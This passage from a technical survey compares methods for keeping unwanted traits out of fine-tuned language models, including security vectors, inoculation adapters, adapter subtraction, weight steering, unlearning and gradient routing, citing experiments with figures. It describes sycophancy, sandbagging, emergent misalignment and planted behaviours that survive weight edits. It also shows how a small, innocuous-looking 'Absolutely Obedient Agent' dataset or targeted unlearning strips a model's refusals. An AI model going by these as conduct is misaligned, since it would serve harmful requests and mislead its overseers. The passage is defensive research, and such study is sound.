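They worked with Llama-2-7B-chat, a safety-trained model, and the unwanted trait was compliance with harmful requests. They trained the security vectors on the 100 most harmful examples from a set of 38,961 that Anthropic had collected by having people try to provoke harmful answers. To keep the vectors effective as the model's weights changed, a further stage alternated between several updates to the vectors and one update to the weights, with both kinds of update reducing the loss on harmful data. *Representation Noising* (2024) reimplemented security vectors to compare them with another defence, but left this stage out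 because the original paper did not give enough detail.

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on up to 1,000 other harmful examples from the same collection. GPT-3.5-turbo scored the harmfulness of the model's replies to three sets of harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5. After plain fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the average rate was 55%. With security vectors it was 0%, the same as before fine-tuning, even though the researchers had trained for more epochs to give the model ample opportunity to learn the behaviour. The average score, which also reflects milder harm, was 1.02 for the original model, 4.09 after plain fine-tuning and 1.06 with the vectors.

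The vectors also worked on a dataset of only ten examples, none with illegal or immoral content, that taught the model to call itself AOA, an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". Plain fine-tuning on these examples raised the harmfulness rate to 60%, while fine-tuning with security vectors kept it at 0%. When someone asked the protected model how to start shoplifting, it called itself AOA and refused. A filter that looks for harmful content would probably have kept all ten examples.

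Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model could still learn a task by mixing the harmful examples with questions about 100 invented people, which the model had to answer in a fixed format. After training with the vectors, the model answered all of these questions correctly, and its harmfulness rate stayed at 0%. This was a fairly easy test of separation, because the harmful answers and the invented profiles were in different examples, so a filter could have separated them too. The harmful examples also came from the same collection as the vectors' training data, so the experiment does not show whether the vectors would work on harmful data of a different kind.

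Protection weakened when fine-tuning used a much higher learning rate than the vectors' training. With vectors trained at 0.001, a model fine-tuned at 0.005 became more harmful, though still much less so than without the vectors. The researchers suspected that the vectors had not adapted to such large weight changes, so they trained new ones at 0.005, which restored the protection. The harmfulness test used only 20 requests, but the result suggests that a developer should match the adapter's training to the fine-tuning run it will be used in.

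### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues came to the same idea from inoculation prompting, and their paper does not cite security vectors. Tan, a co-author, proposed replacing the prompt with an adapter. His first experiments did not give positive results, but Riché later made the method work.

Their experiments are harder than the earlier ones because the task data are entangled and the adapter learns the unwanted trait from a different source, such as the misaligned chat conversations for the French dataset. The developer therefore does not need to read the task examples or know which ones are bad.

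#### Control experiments

Attaching any frozen adapter changes the training conditions, and that alone might weaken the unwanted trait in the deployed model. Riché and colleagues tested this with two kinds of control adapter. One had random weights, scaled to the same overall size as the real adapter's, and training with it gave results similar to plain fine-tuning in all nine setups.

The other control adapter carried an unrelated trait. For example, where the unwanted trait was harmful financial advice, the control adapter made the model write in capital letters. In several setups, this adapter reduced the unwanted trait compared with plain fine-tuning, though significantly less than the correct adapter did. It also reduced the wanted trait. Riché and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to show both traits only when the unrelated adapter was present, so both weakened when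 it was removed.

This complicates the gradient-based explanation. An unrelated adapter should not make reckless advice more predictable, so smaller gradients towards that advice can't easily explain its effect. This dependence on the training conditions may also account for part of the suppression from a correct adapter. But the correct adapter suppressed the trait much better, so what the adapter carries clearly matters.

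In a third experiment, Riché and colleagues tested whether the adapter's training data should resemble the task data. In six setups, they trained a second adapter on the same user messages as the task, with the answers rewritten to show only the unwanted trait. These matched adapters did not suppress the trait significantly better than those trained on unrelated conversations. A developer could therefore train one adapter for, say, sycophancy and reuse it for many tasks on the same base model. The researchers used varied conversations throughout, so a narrow set of examples might not work as well.

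#### Gated adapters

The plain inoculation adapter suppresses the unwanted trait strongly, but the deployed model also loses some of the wanted trait. The task adapter is always trained together with the frozen adapter, so it may learn to produce French only in combination with it. Riché and colleagues designed two variants that address this with gates, small trainable functions that reduce the frozen adapter's effect where it is not needed.

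An adapter of rank r has r components. Each row of Aᵤ measures one feature of the input, and the matching column of Bᵤ determines what the component adds to the output. In the gated inoculation adapter, each component gets its own gate value between 0 and 1, calculated afresh for every token:

g(x) = σ(Gx + b)

gated contribution = Bᵤ(g(x) ⊙ Aᵤx)

Here x is the layer's input for the current token, and G and b are the gate's trainable weights. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If the adapter has two components with Aᵤx = (4, 1), gate values of (0.9, 0.1) keep the first almost fully active and the second nearly off, so Bᵤ receives (3.6, 0.1).

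All the gates start half open, and training adjusts them along with the task adapter to reduce the same loss. A gate tends to open where its component helps to predict the data and close where the component makes prediction worse. Where it closes, the task adapter learns under conditions more like those in deployment. The gates' learning rate is 30 times the task adapter's, because they need to settle before the task adapter has learned to compensate for the frozen adapter. The gates add about 5% to the number of parameters in the frozen adapter.

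However, a partly closed gate gives less protection. If it lowers the probability of "alone" from 0.90 to 0.60, the push to learn that word rises from 0.10 to 0.40.

The complementary-gated inoculation adapter also gates the task adapter, in the opposite direction:

Bᵤ(g(x) ⊙ Aᵤx) + Bₜ((1 − g(x)) ⊙ Aₜx)

At a gate value of 0.9, the frozen component runs at 90% strength and the matching task component at 10%. The gradient reaching the task component also falls to a tenth, so the task adapter learns mainly from tokens where the frozen adapter is turned down. This variant also has a separate gate for each adapted weight matrix, whereas the simpler one shares a gate across all adapted matrices in a layer.

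The developer discards the gates along with the frozen adapter, so the task adapter always runs at full strength in deployment, which it never did in training. This mismatch might help explain why the complementary-gated models wrote less coherent answers than the clean-data reference in three of the nine setups, while the other two variants matched or exceeded it.

On average, both kinds of gate preserved more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one, and the complementary gates did both to a greater extent. They also left more triggers that could bring the unwanted trait back. The averages are uncertain, and the best variant differs between setups. A developer has to choose a variant before task training, and Riché and colleagues have no reliable way to predict which will work best.

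### Traits that a prompt cannot elicit

Inoculation prompting works by the same mechanism but uses a prompt requesting the unwanted trait instead of an adapter. It is much simpler to use, but it works only if the request makes the bad answers more probable. If the model refuses the request or cannot fulfil it, the probabilities hardly change, so training pushes the model towards the trait almost as strongly as before. Riché and colleagues built three setups with this problem.

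In the first, the unwanted trait was a new capability, writing in a cipher, and the wanted trait was speaking French, with or without the cipher. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word forward 7 places in the alphabet, the second 8 places and so on, returning to 0 after a shift of 20. The French word "chat", for example, becomes "jpjd". The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 50,000 answers that they had translated into French and then enciphered. The model could not use the cipher when a prompt explained it, so inoculation prompting failed to prevent the model from learning it.

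The researchers trained the inoculation adapter on 48,096 enciphered answers from a different source. With all three variants, the model then learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the task data contained no French in plain text. The frozen adapter presumably handled the encryption during training, leaving the task adapter to learn French. This is probably the clearest example of the two adapters handling different parts of the task.

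The result is a weaker test of suppression because the model learned the cipher poorly even without a countermeasure. After plain fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the quality of its decoded French was close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. It reached about 0.05 with 15,000 examples and only a little over 0.20 with all 50,000.

In the second setup, the unwanted trait was hate speech and the wanted trait was writing in capital letters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to write hate speech when the inoculation prompt asked for it, and inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the trait, but all three kinds of inoculation adapter did. An adapter avoids the refusal because the developer trains the behaviour directly into the adapter's weights.

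The third setup used Gemma-2-27B, a base model without instruction training, which follows system prompts unreliably. The wanted trait was again capital letters, and the unwanted one was sycophancy. An adapter trained on sycophantic conversations would have taught this model to follow instructions as well as to flatter. The researchers therefore trained a temporary adapter for following instructions and kept it attached while they trained the inoculation adapter. Because the temporary adapter already supplied that skill, the inoculation adapter mainly had to learn sycophancy. Only the three variants suppressed sycophancy in this setup, and they did so partially.

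Preventative steering, which adds a fixed activation vector during training, performed well in two of the three setups, so a developer who cannot elicit a trait with a prompt does not always need an adapter. But the researchers normally derive the vector from answers in which a prompt does elicit the trait, and for these setups they had to relax their standards for choosing such answers.

### How much of the wanted trait is lost

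Other researchers later found a much greater loss of the wanted trait. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) compared several methods on three newer models, each trained on 5,000 examples about extreme sports. The unwanted trait was again reckless advice, and the wanted trait was including at least one sentence of historical background, such as where the sport began. A judge scored how dangerous the advice was from 0 to 1, and the scores were averaged over several kinds of system prompt that did not ask for recklessness.

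| Method | Model | Answers with historical background | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% | 0.887 |
| | Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 0.769 |
| | OLMo-3.1-32B | 49.5% | 0.425 |
| Inoculation adapter | Qwen3.6-27B | 2.5% | 0.321 |
| | Gemma-4-31B | 6.0% | 0.220 |
| | OLMo-3.1-32B | 1.3% | 0.320 |
| Inoculation prompting | Qwen3.6-27B | 19.3% | 0.285 |
| | Gemma-4-31B | 14.3% | 0.194 |
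| | OLMo-3.1-32B | 25.8% | 0.424 |
| Stratified inoculation prompting | Qwen3.6-27B | 96.2% | 0.137 |
| | Gemma-4-31B | 77.0% | 0.124 |
| | OLMo-3.1-32B | 48.5% | 0.244 |

The inoculation adapter removed nearly all of the wanted trait but only part of the unwanted one. A model that learns almost nothing from its data will also give advice that is less reckless, so the lower danger scores are weak evidence that the adapter suppressed recklessness selectively.

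Africa and Holmes do not say which variant they used or how they trained the adapter, and both could matter a great deal. If the adapter's own training answers included historical background, the adapter would have supplied the wanted trait along with the unwanted one, leaving little training signal for the task weights to learn either. Their learning rate was also a tenth of the one Riché and colleagues normally used, but that can't be the whole explanation, because plain fine-tuning at the same rate taught the wanted trait well. The result shows that a developer cannot assume the wanted trait will survive, though not that inoculation adapters always fail this badly.

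The last method in the table, stratified inoculation prompting, suggests a possible remedy. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, including Riché, argue in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) that inoculating every example never shows the model the wanted trait on its own. Their method presents a small set of clean examples under ordinary prompts and adds the request for the unwanted trait only to the remaining examples. The clean examples make up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeat them until they fill 25% of the training run.

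These clean examples have to show the wanted trait. In one experiment, Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to teach a model French without also teaching it to write in capitals. The model still spoke French when the clean examples were in French, but with neutral examples, which showed neither trait, it spoke little more French than before training.

The equivalent for adapters would be to detach the inoculation adapter whenever the model trains on a clean example. The task adapter would then sometimes be trained to produce the wanted trait without the inoculation adapter, which is also the purpose of the gates. Neither paper tests this, and it would require clean examples, which the plain method does not need.

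### Unknown traits and reinforcement learning

The developer has to know the unwanted trait in advance and be able to demonstrate it. An adapter for sycophancy gives no particular protection against sandbagging. Detectors based on persona vectors have the same weakness. Another model can easily produce demonstrations of some traits by rewriting ordinary answers to be malicious or flattering. Demonstrations are harder to produce for a subtle trait, such as writing deliberately mediocre code, that even a judge struggles to recognise.

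All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. If the inoculation adapter were attached while the model wrote, the model would produce more bad answers, and some of those might earn a high reward. Riché and colleagues note that inoculation prompts can shift a model towards unwanted strategies in this way. A method called recontextualisation reduces the problem for prompts by generating answers under a prompt that discourages the behaviour, then training on them under one that encourages it. A developer could similarly attach the adapter only for the weight updates, but nobody appears to have tested inoculation adapters in reinforcement learning.

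### Unlearning with inoculation adapters

An inoculation adapter has to be in place before the model learns the trait. Once the trait is in the deployed weights, attaching and then detaching an adapter that makes the trait more probable does not remove it. Warncke, a co-author, ran initial experiments on using inoculation adapters for unlearning, but Riché and colleagues left these experiments out of the paper, and no follow-up seems to have appeared.

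The closest published work concerns knowledge, not behaviour. In *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*, Grimes, Kuo and colleagues confine what a model learns from each document to a small set of adapter parameters. The developer can then make the model forget any combination of documents immediately by leaving out their parameters. They report strong results on TOFU, a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget facts about fictitious authors. This method also requires preparation, because the developer has to assign documents to separate parameters from the start, and it removes everything the model learned from a document, including anything the developer wanted to keep.

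## Adapters subtracted or trained to undo the trait after fine-tuning

A developer who finds the unwanted trait after fine-tuning can train an adapter to produce the trait and then subtract that adapter from the model's weights, or train a new adapter to suppress the trait.

### Task arithmetic

Subtraction comes from task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They treat the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning as a vector:

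τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. To remove a behaviour, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to misbehave, calculates τ for that copy, and subtracts it from the model that needs repair:

θ_new = θ − λτ

The number λ sets the strength of the subtraction, and the developer chooses it by trying several values on held-out data. If both updates are LoRA adapters, with BₜAₜ learned from the flawed task data and BᵤAᵤ trained to show the trait, each repaired layer computes

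Wx + BₜAₜx − λBᵤAᵤx

Suppose fine-tuning added 3 units of skill and 2 units of the unwanted trait. The trait adapter contains 2 units of the trait and also 1 unit of skill, perhaps because its training answers were fluent and on topic. Subtracting it at λ = 1 gives

(3, 2) − (1, 2) = (2, 0)

Subtracting the adapter removes the trait and a third of the skill. If the adapter captured only 1.5 units of the trait, 0.5 would remain. Raising λ to 4/3 would remove the rest but reduce the skill further, to about 1.7. A higher λ would push the trait below zero, so a model corrected for flattery might start to contradict users who are right.

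The example assumes that the effects of weight changes add up. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that a weight update is equivalent to a shift in the model's activations, but only to first order, so the equivalence may fail for large changes. A strong subtraction is therefore less predictable than a weak one.

Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on GPT-2 Large, an early language model. They fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts that text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. Fine-tuning the original model on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2.

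Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to LoRA. Changing the sign of every weight in an adapter leaves its effect unchanged, because (−B)(−A) = BA, so they changed the sign of B alone. In their version of the GPT-2 experiment, reversing an adapter cut toxic outputs from 5.8% to 0.1%, while reversing a full fine-tune cut them to 2.0% and raised perplexity more. They suggest that an adapter changes fewer parameters and so disturbs fewer unrelated abilities.

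They then tried the method on Alpaca-LoRA, an adapter that teaches the LLaMA model to follow instructions. They trained it further on 26,792 toxic examples and subtracted only the change this training made, scaled by 0.4. The share of toxic replies to 100 toxic instructions fell from 20% to 6%. On ordinary instructions, GPT-4's rating of the model's helpfulness dropped slightly, from 7.87 to 7.63.

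Neither team was repairing a flawed fine-tune. GPT-2 had learned its toxicity in pretraining, and the model had no newly learned skill that subtraction could damage. These results show that subtraction can reduce a broad behaviour, but they provide little evidence about whether it can separate two traits that a model learned from the same examples.

### Subtracting less of the skill

*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* tries to keep the skill by subtracting only part of the trait adapter. Its method, Ext-Sub, uses one adapter trained on ordinary instruction data and another trained on untruthful or toxic answers. It works through their update matrices row by row. If v₊ and v₋ are matching rows from the good and the bad adapter, then

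g = v₊/‖v₊‖ + v₋/‖v₋‖

e = v₋ − (v₋ · g) g/‖g‖²

v_new = v₊ − λe

The direction g lies halfway between the two rows and represents what they have in common, such as the ability to write coherent text. The method subtracts only the remainder e, which is at right angles to g and represents the fault.

The researchers compared Ext-Sub with plain subtraction on LLaMA-7B. Plain subtraction damaged the model's language at strengths of about 0.6 and above. At that strength, the model answered that a tortoise is faster than a hare in real life, then repeated nearly identical sentences about the tortoise's shell. Ext-Sub caused no such damage at a strength of 2.

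On 200 test instructions, 12.5% of answers were toxic before subtraction. Plain subtraction at its best setting reduced this to 10%, and Ext-Sub reduced it to 6%. With a different instruction dataset, the rates were 14.5% before subtraction, 16% after plain subtraction and 10.5% after Ext-Sub. A difference of one or two points is only a few answers here, but Ext-Sub had a lower rate than plain subtraction with both datasets.

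Ext-Sub is designed for cases where the good adapter lacks the unwanted trait. If a developer uses it to repair a flawed fine-tune, both adapters contain the trait, and the method preserves part of it as shared ability. Applied to the rows (3, 2) and (1, 2) from the earlier example, Ext-Sub at λ = 1 leaves about 3.4 units of skill and 1.6 of the original 2 units of the trait.

Comparing the bad update with unrelated ones avoids this problem, as long as the unrelated ones do not have the trait. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, compared a toxic update to Llama-2-7B with updates from seven published fine-tunes of the same model, on subjects such as physics and ancient Rome. For each update matrix, they calculated the projection

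P = UUᵀ

where the columns of U are the matrix's left singular vectors, which span the outputs it can produce. They then multiplied the projections together. A direction common to all the updates passes through this product almost unchanged, with an eigenvalue near 1, while a direction missing from any of them shrinks. They treated directions with eigenvalues above 0.85 as shared and subtracted only the rest of the toxic update.

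| Llama-2-7B | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Average on four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole toxic update subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Only the unshared part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2–34.7 |

The last row gives a range for ability because the researchers made a separate toxic update for each toxicity test. Subtracting the whole update hardly reduced toxicity on ToxiGen and reduced ability more. The selective method preserved ability better when the researchers compared the toxic update with more of the unrelated updates. Its results were close to those of Model Surgery, an existing method that edits the weights a probe has linked to toxicity, but the selective method did not need access to the model's activations.

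### Contrastive weight steering

The skill can also be made to cancel before the subtraction. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), Fierro and Roger fine-tune two small LoRA adapters, one on answers that show the trait and one on answers that show its opposite. The difference between the resulting models gives a direction for the trait:

w = θ₊ − θ₋

θ_new = θ − λw

The model writes both sets of answers, one under system prompts designed to elicit the trait and the other under prompts designed to elicit its opposite. The researchers remove these prompts before training. Anything the two fine-tunes have in common, such as the subject of the questions or the style of the answers, should mostly cancel in w.

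Suppose the first fine-tune adds 1 unit of skill and 2 units of the trait, and the second adds 1 unit of skill and removes 1 unit of the trait. Their difference is (1, 2) − (1, −1) = (0, 3). Subtracting two thirds of this difference from the flawed update (3, 2) leaves (3, 0), which removes the trait and keeps all of the skill. Real adapters will not cancel this neatly, because the two fine-tunes never learn exactly the same skill.

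Fierro and Roger first used weight steering to make models more or less sycophantic. They compared it with activation steering, which adds a persona vector while the model runs, and with fine-tuning on one of the two sets of answers. Activation steering was weak on questions that differed considerably from the training data. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing what the model said and not just its tone.

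Their second sycophancy experiment is closer to repairing a flawed fine-tune. They trained a model on questions about greatest common divisors in which the user suggests an answer that is always right. The model can fit this data either by calculating the answer or by agreeing with the user, and a filter would have no faulty examples to remove. In the test questions the user's suggestion is always wrong, so agreeing produces an error. Weight steering removed some, but not all, of the sycophancy the model had learned and preserved its gains on the task.

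They also fine-tuned a model never to refuse questions from a set of school maths problems, then tested it on harmful requests written in the same style. The training had made it refuse too few of these. A weight direction derived from a narrow set of blatantly harmful questions restored refusals, while activation steering based on the same data did not. Simply mixing the refusal examples into the fine-tuning data also generalised surprisingly well. This requires retraining, so it cannot be used on a finished model, but it would be a reasonable first choice for a developer who knows about the problem in advance.

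Fierro and Roger tested only one kind of activation steering and did not compare their method with preventative steering. They checked for side effects mainly with multiple-choice tests, which could miss changes in longer answers.

The same direction can also help detect a trait. If fine-tuning moves the weights towards an "evil" direction, the cosine similarity between the weight change and that direction should be high. With a few exceptions, this similarity separated datasets that cause emergent misalignment from harmless ones, without the need to find a prompt on which the model misbehaves.

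### The component shared by all inputs

It is not obvious why subtraction should work on questions that the trait adapter never saw in training. An adapter's output depends on its input, so an adapter trained on flattering business advice could in principle have a completely different effect on a question about medicine. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, suggest an answer. They split what an adapter adds to a layer into two parts:

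BAz = BAμ + BA(z − μ)

Here z is the layer's input and μ is its average over many prompts. The first part, BAμ, is the same for every prompt, while the second part varies and averages zero.

They trained rank-8 adapters on 18 models and 26 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks taught traits, such as answering in a given language, persona or format. Keeping only the shared part preserved 88% of the adapter's effect on these traits. Removing the shared part and keeping the rest preserved 33%. (These figures need not add up to 100%, because either part can produce some of the behaviour by itself.)

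If an unwanted trait also comes mostly from a constant shift, subtracting an adapter with a similar shift should weaken the trait on nearly all prompts, including those unlike the adapter's training data. The traits in this study were harmless, so extending the result to misalignment is an inference, though the success of persona vectors is some evidence for it.

For the trait to cancel, the two shifts must also point in nearly the same direction. Gröger and colleagues compared their adapters with a separate method that learns only one constant vector per layer. For the same behaviour, the shifts produced by the two methods had an average cosine similarity of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for random adapters. If the trait in a flawed model and the trait in the subtracted adapter matched no better than this, the best choice of λ would still leave a shift 85% as long as the original (√(1 − 0.53²)).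 The behaviour might fall much more than the length does, because some parts of the shift may not contribute to it. Even so, the figure suggests that the trait adapter should come from the same base model and from data that produce the trait in a similar way.

A constant shift can also make a model speak French, so subtracting an adapter can remove French even when it is the wanted trait. An adapter trained on reckless answers in French would contain this shift, and subtracting the adapter would make the model speak less French on every prompt. Reckless answers in English are therefore better training data for the adapter.

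Subtraction should work less well on behaviour that depends heavily on the prompt. When Gröger and colleagues taught models an arbitrary cipher or lookup table, the shared part alone preserved 74% of the effect, less than for the other behaviours. A trait that appears only under a trigger is a more extreme case, because a constant shift is the same whether or not the prompt contains the trigger.

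### A misalignment persona under LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt studied such a direction for emergent misalignment. They took the difference between Qwen2.5-32B's average activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones as the direction of a "misalignment persona". They did not subtract adapters, but their results bear on when subtraction has something to remove.

To test whether the direction causes misalignment, they extracted it from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction. The effect is small but clearly above the control. They also removed the direction from a model that they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. If p is the persona direction scaled to length 1, each activation h becomes

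h − (h · p)p

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a direction derived from the model itself reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, so about half of the misalignment remained. Removing a random direction made no difference.

When the training data were insecure code, LoRA moved the activations towards this persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away. The cosine similarity between the change in activations and the persona direction was 0.17 for LoRA at rank 1, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, even though the rank-64 model wrote more insecure code.

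Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses the existing persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill directly. If so, subtracting a misalignment adapter might repair a LoRA model but would have little to cancel in a fully fine-tuned one, which would keep writing insecure code.

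This contrast may not hold widely. The 7B and 14B models in the same family showed little misalignment at any rank, and the comparison across ranks used one training run per rank. On a second set of test texts, even the LoRA adapters moved the instruction-tuned model slightly away from the persona, though less than full fine-tuning did.

The timing of the intervention also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model. Steering with random directions did not increase it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that this is the reverse of preventative steering, which adds the trait's vector during training.

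The gradient argument for inoculation adapters predicts this result. Steering away from the persona during training makes the bad answers less probable, so training changes the weights more to produce them, and those changes remain when the steering stops. A developer can therefore subtract a trait after training, but doing so during training may strengthen it.

A direction can also be removed from the adapter's own weights. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, did this with adapters that contained a deliberately planted behaviour. The behaviour no longer appeared in ordinary tests, but enough of it remained in the edited weights that further training easily restored it. They conclude that a clean test score shows suppression but does not by itself prove that the behaviour has been erased.

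### Adapters trained to unlearn

Instead of subtracting a bad adapter, a developer can freeze the flawed model and train a new adapter to counteract the trait. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* describes work that does this by gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training and increases the loss on bad examples. A second term usually protects the model's other abilities:

minimise −L_bad + μL_keep

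L_bad is the usual loss on examples that show the trait, L_keep is the loss on examples of what the model should still do, and μ sets the weight of the second term. Training changes only the new adapter's matrices.

The first term has no lower limit. In ordinary training, the push towards a token is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it shrinks as the token becomes more likely. Gradient ascent reverses the push, which then grows as the token becomes less likely. Training therefore keeps pushing hard against words the model has already stopped using, and this damages the rest of its language.

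Ilharco and colleagues also tested gradient ascent on GPT-2, without a term for preserving ability. Toxic outputs fell to 0%, but perplexity rose above 10¹⁰. Guessing uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 50,000, so the model had become far worse at predicting text than random guessing.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, limits the push. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, use this loss, which for one bad answer simplifies to

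(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. The strength of the push against the answer is 2r^β/(1 + r^β). It starts at 1, as in gradient ascent on the whole answer, and approaches 0 as the answer becomes rare. With β = 1, it has fallen to about 0.18 by the time the answer is a tenth as likely as it was.

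In *LUNE*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid gradient ascent. They choose a substitute answer for each prompt and train a LoRA adapter on it with ordinary fine-tuning. For example, to make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France, they train it to answer "Lyon". Because the adapter has a definite target, the loss stops driving updates once the model gives the new answer.

They tested LUNE on four benchmarks of factual knowledge. On one covering real-world facts, Mistral-7B stopped giving the unwanted fact in 88.5% of cases with LUNE, compared with 82.1% for NPO, 76.8% for task arithmetic and 68.9% for gradient ascent. LUNE also best preserved performance on unrelated tasks, keeping 93.7% of the original level, compared with 86.1% for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent did much less damage here than in the GPT-2 experiment, so its results depend on how the developer applies it.

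The substitute answers had to contradict the fact directly. The success rate on the same benchmark fell to 78.0% with hedged answers, such as that Paris may not always be considered the capital, and to 65.3% with loosely related statements about France.

These results concern knowledge, and the approach is different for behaviour. LUNE trains a model to replace true answers with false ones, but a developer repairing reckless advice would train it to give good answers, which is just further fine-tuning on good data. Askin and colleagues call this realignment. They merge the misaligned adapter into the base model, attach a fresh LoRA adapter and train it on good answers. Drake and Eberstadt cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which a small corrective dataset was enough to realign a misaligned model. Such a repair may need far fewer good answers than the clean-data reference,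 because the model has already learned the wanted trait.

If a developer distributes the new adapter as a separate file, anyone can detach it and recover the flawed model. Merging the adapter into the weights prevents this, though further training may still bring the trait back.

### Damage to neighbouring behaviour

Unlearning one behaviour can change other, untargeted behaviours. Mushtaq and colleagues showed this by removing the refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour developers normally want. A company might have a legitimate reason to remove refusals in one domain, for example in a tool for security researchers, while keeping them everywhere else.

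They collected a model's refusals in a single domain and used NPO to make them less likely. In one experiment the domain was "safety", a category of harmful requests drawn from public benchmarks. They then measured how often Mistral-7B refused requests in seven domains. They also tried adding ordinary training on refusals from the other domains and on some harmless examples:

| Domain | Refusals before | After unlearning "safety" refusals | With other refusals added to training |
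|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 16.7% | 26.0% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Toxicity | 100.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |

Refusals of biased requests fell almost as much as refusals in the target domain, and refusals about cybersecurity nearly disappeared. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 59.1% to 58.0%, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the problem. The added examples fully restored refusals about cybersecurity but only partly restored those about bias, privacy, and medical and legal questions.

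How far the unlearning spread to other domains depended on the target. When the researchers unlearned cybersecurity refusals instead, Mistral's refusals in that domain fell from 67% to 6%. Its "safety" refusals fell from 94% to 64%, but its refusals about bias barely changed. This is consistent with the model's internal representations before unlearning. The direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the one for "safety", while the "safety" direction overlapped with those for every other domain. But two targets are only weak evidence that such similarities can predict how unlearning spreads.

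Mushtaq and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment, but they measured only the loss of refusals, not whether models gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers caused similar losses, so the effect is not specific to unlearning.

When a developer removes a harmful trait, some of this spread may be welcome, since making a model less reckless about sport might also make it less reckless about medicine. But the spread could equally make the model refuse reasonable questions about risk. The examples in L_keep therefore need to cover behaviour close to the target, because ordinary text and general knowledge questions would not reveal or prevent this damage.

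## When only some of the bad data has been identified

When a filter misses a bad example, the model trains on it as it would in plain fine-tuning. Inoculation adapters and adapter subtraction need no labels on the task data, but they don't use the labels a developer does have.

Two other methods work with incomplete labels. Gradient routing sends what the model learns from the known bad examples into removable weights, which may also absorb much of what it learns from the unidentified ones. Stratified inoculation prompting relies on a small set of examples that the developer is confident are clean.

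### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer decide which weights each example may change. The network still computes its predictions in the usual way. The difference is in backpropagation, which carries the gradient of the loss backwards through the network:

g(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

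Here g(v) is the gradient at node v, and the sum covers every node u that takes v's output as an input. Ordinary backpropagation has α = 1 everywhere. In gradient routing, the developer chooses α separately for each example, and setting α to 0 for a connection blocks the gradient along it.

Cloud and colleagues used this idea to remove a topic from a small model that they trained from scratch on children's stories. The topic was forests, and 20% of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodland. Their procedure has three steps:

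1. **Expand.** Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. **Route.** Train on all the stories. For selected words in the stories labelled as forest stories, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that mainly the new neurons learn from them. All other text trains the whole network, including any forest stories that nobody labelled.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

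The researchers compared gradient routing with filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled forest stories. Whenever some forest stories were unlabelled, gradient routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, even after further training on 64 forest stories. When all forest stories were labelled, filtering resisted this retraining best. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of data routed.

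### Why unlabelled examples are partly absorbed

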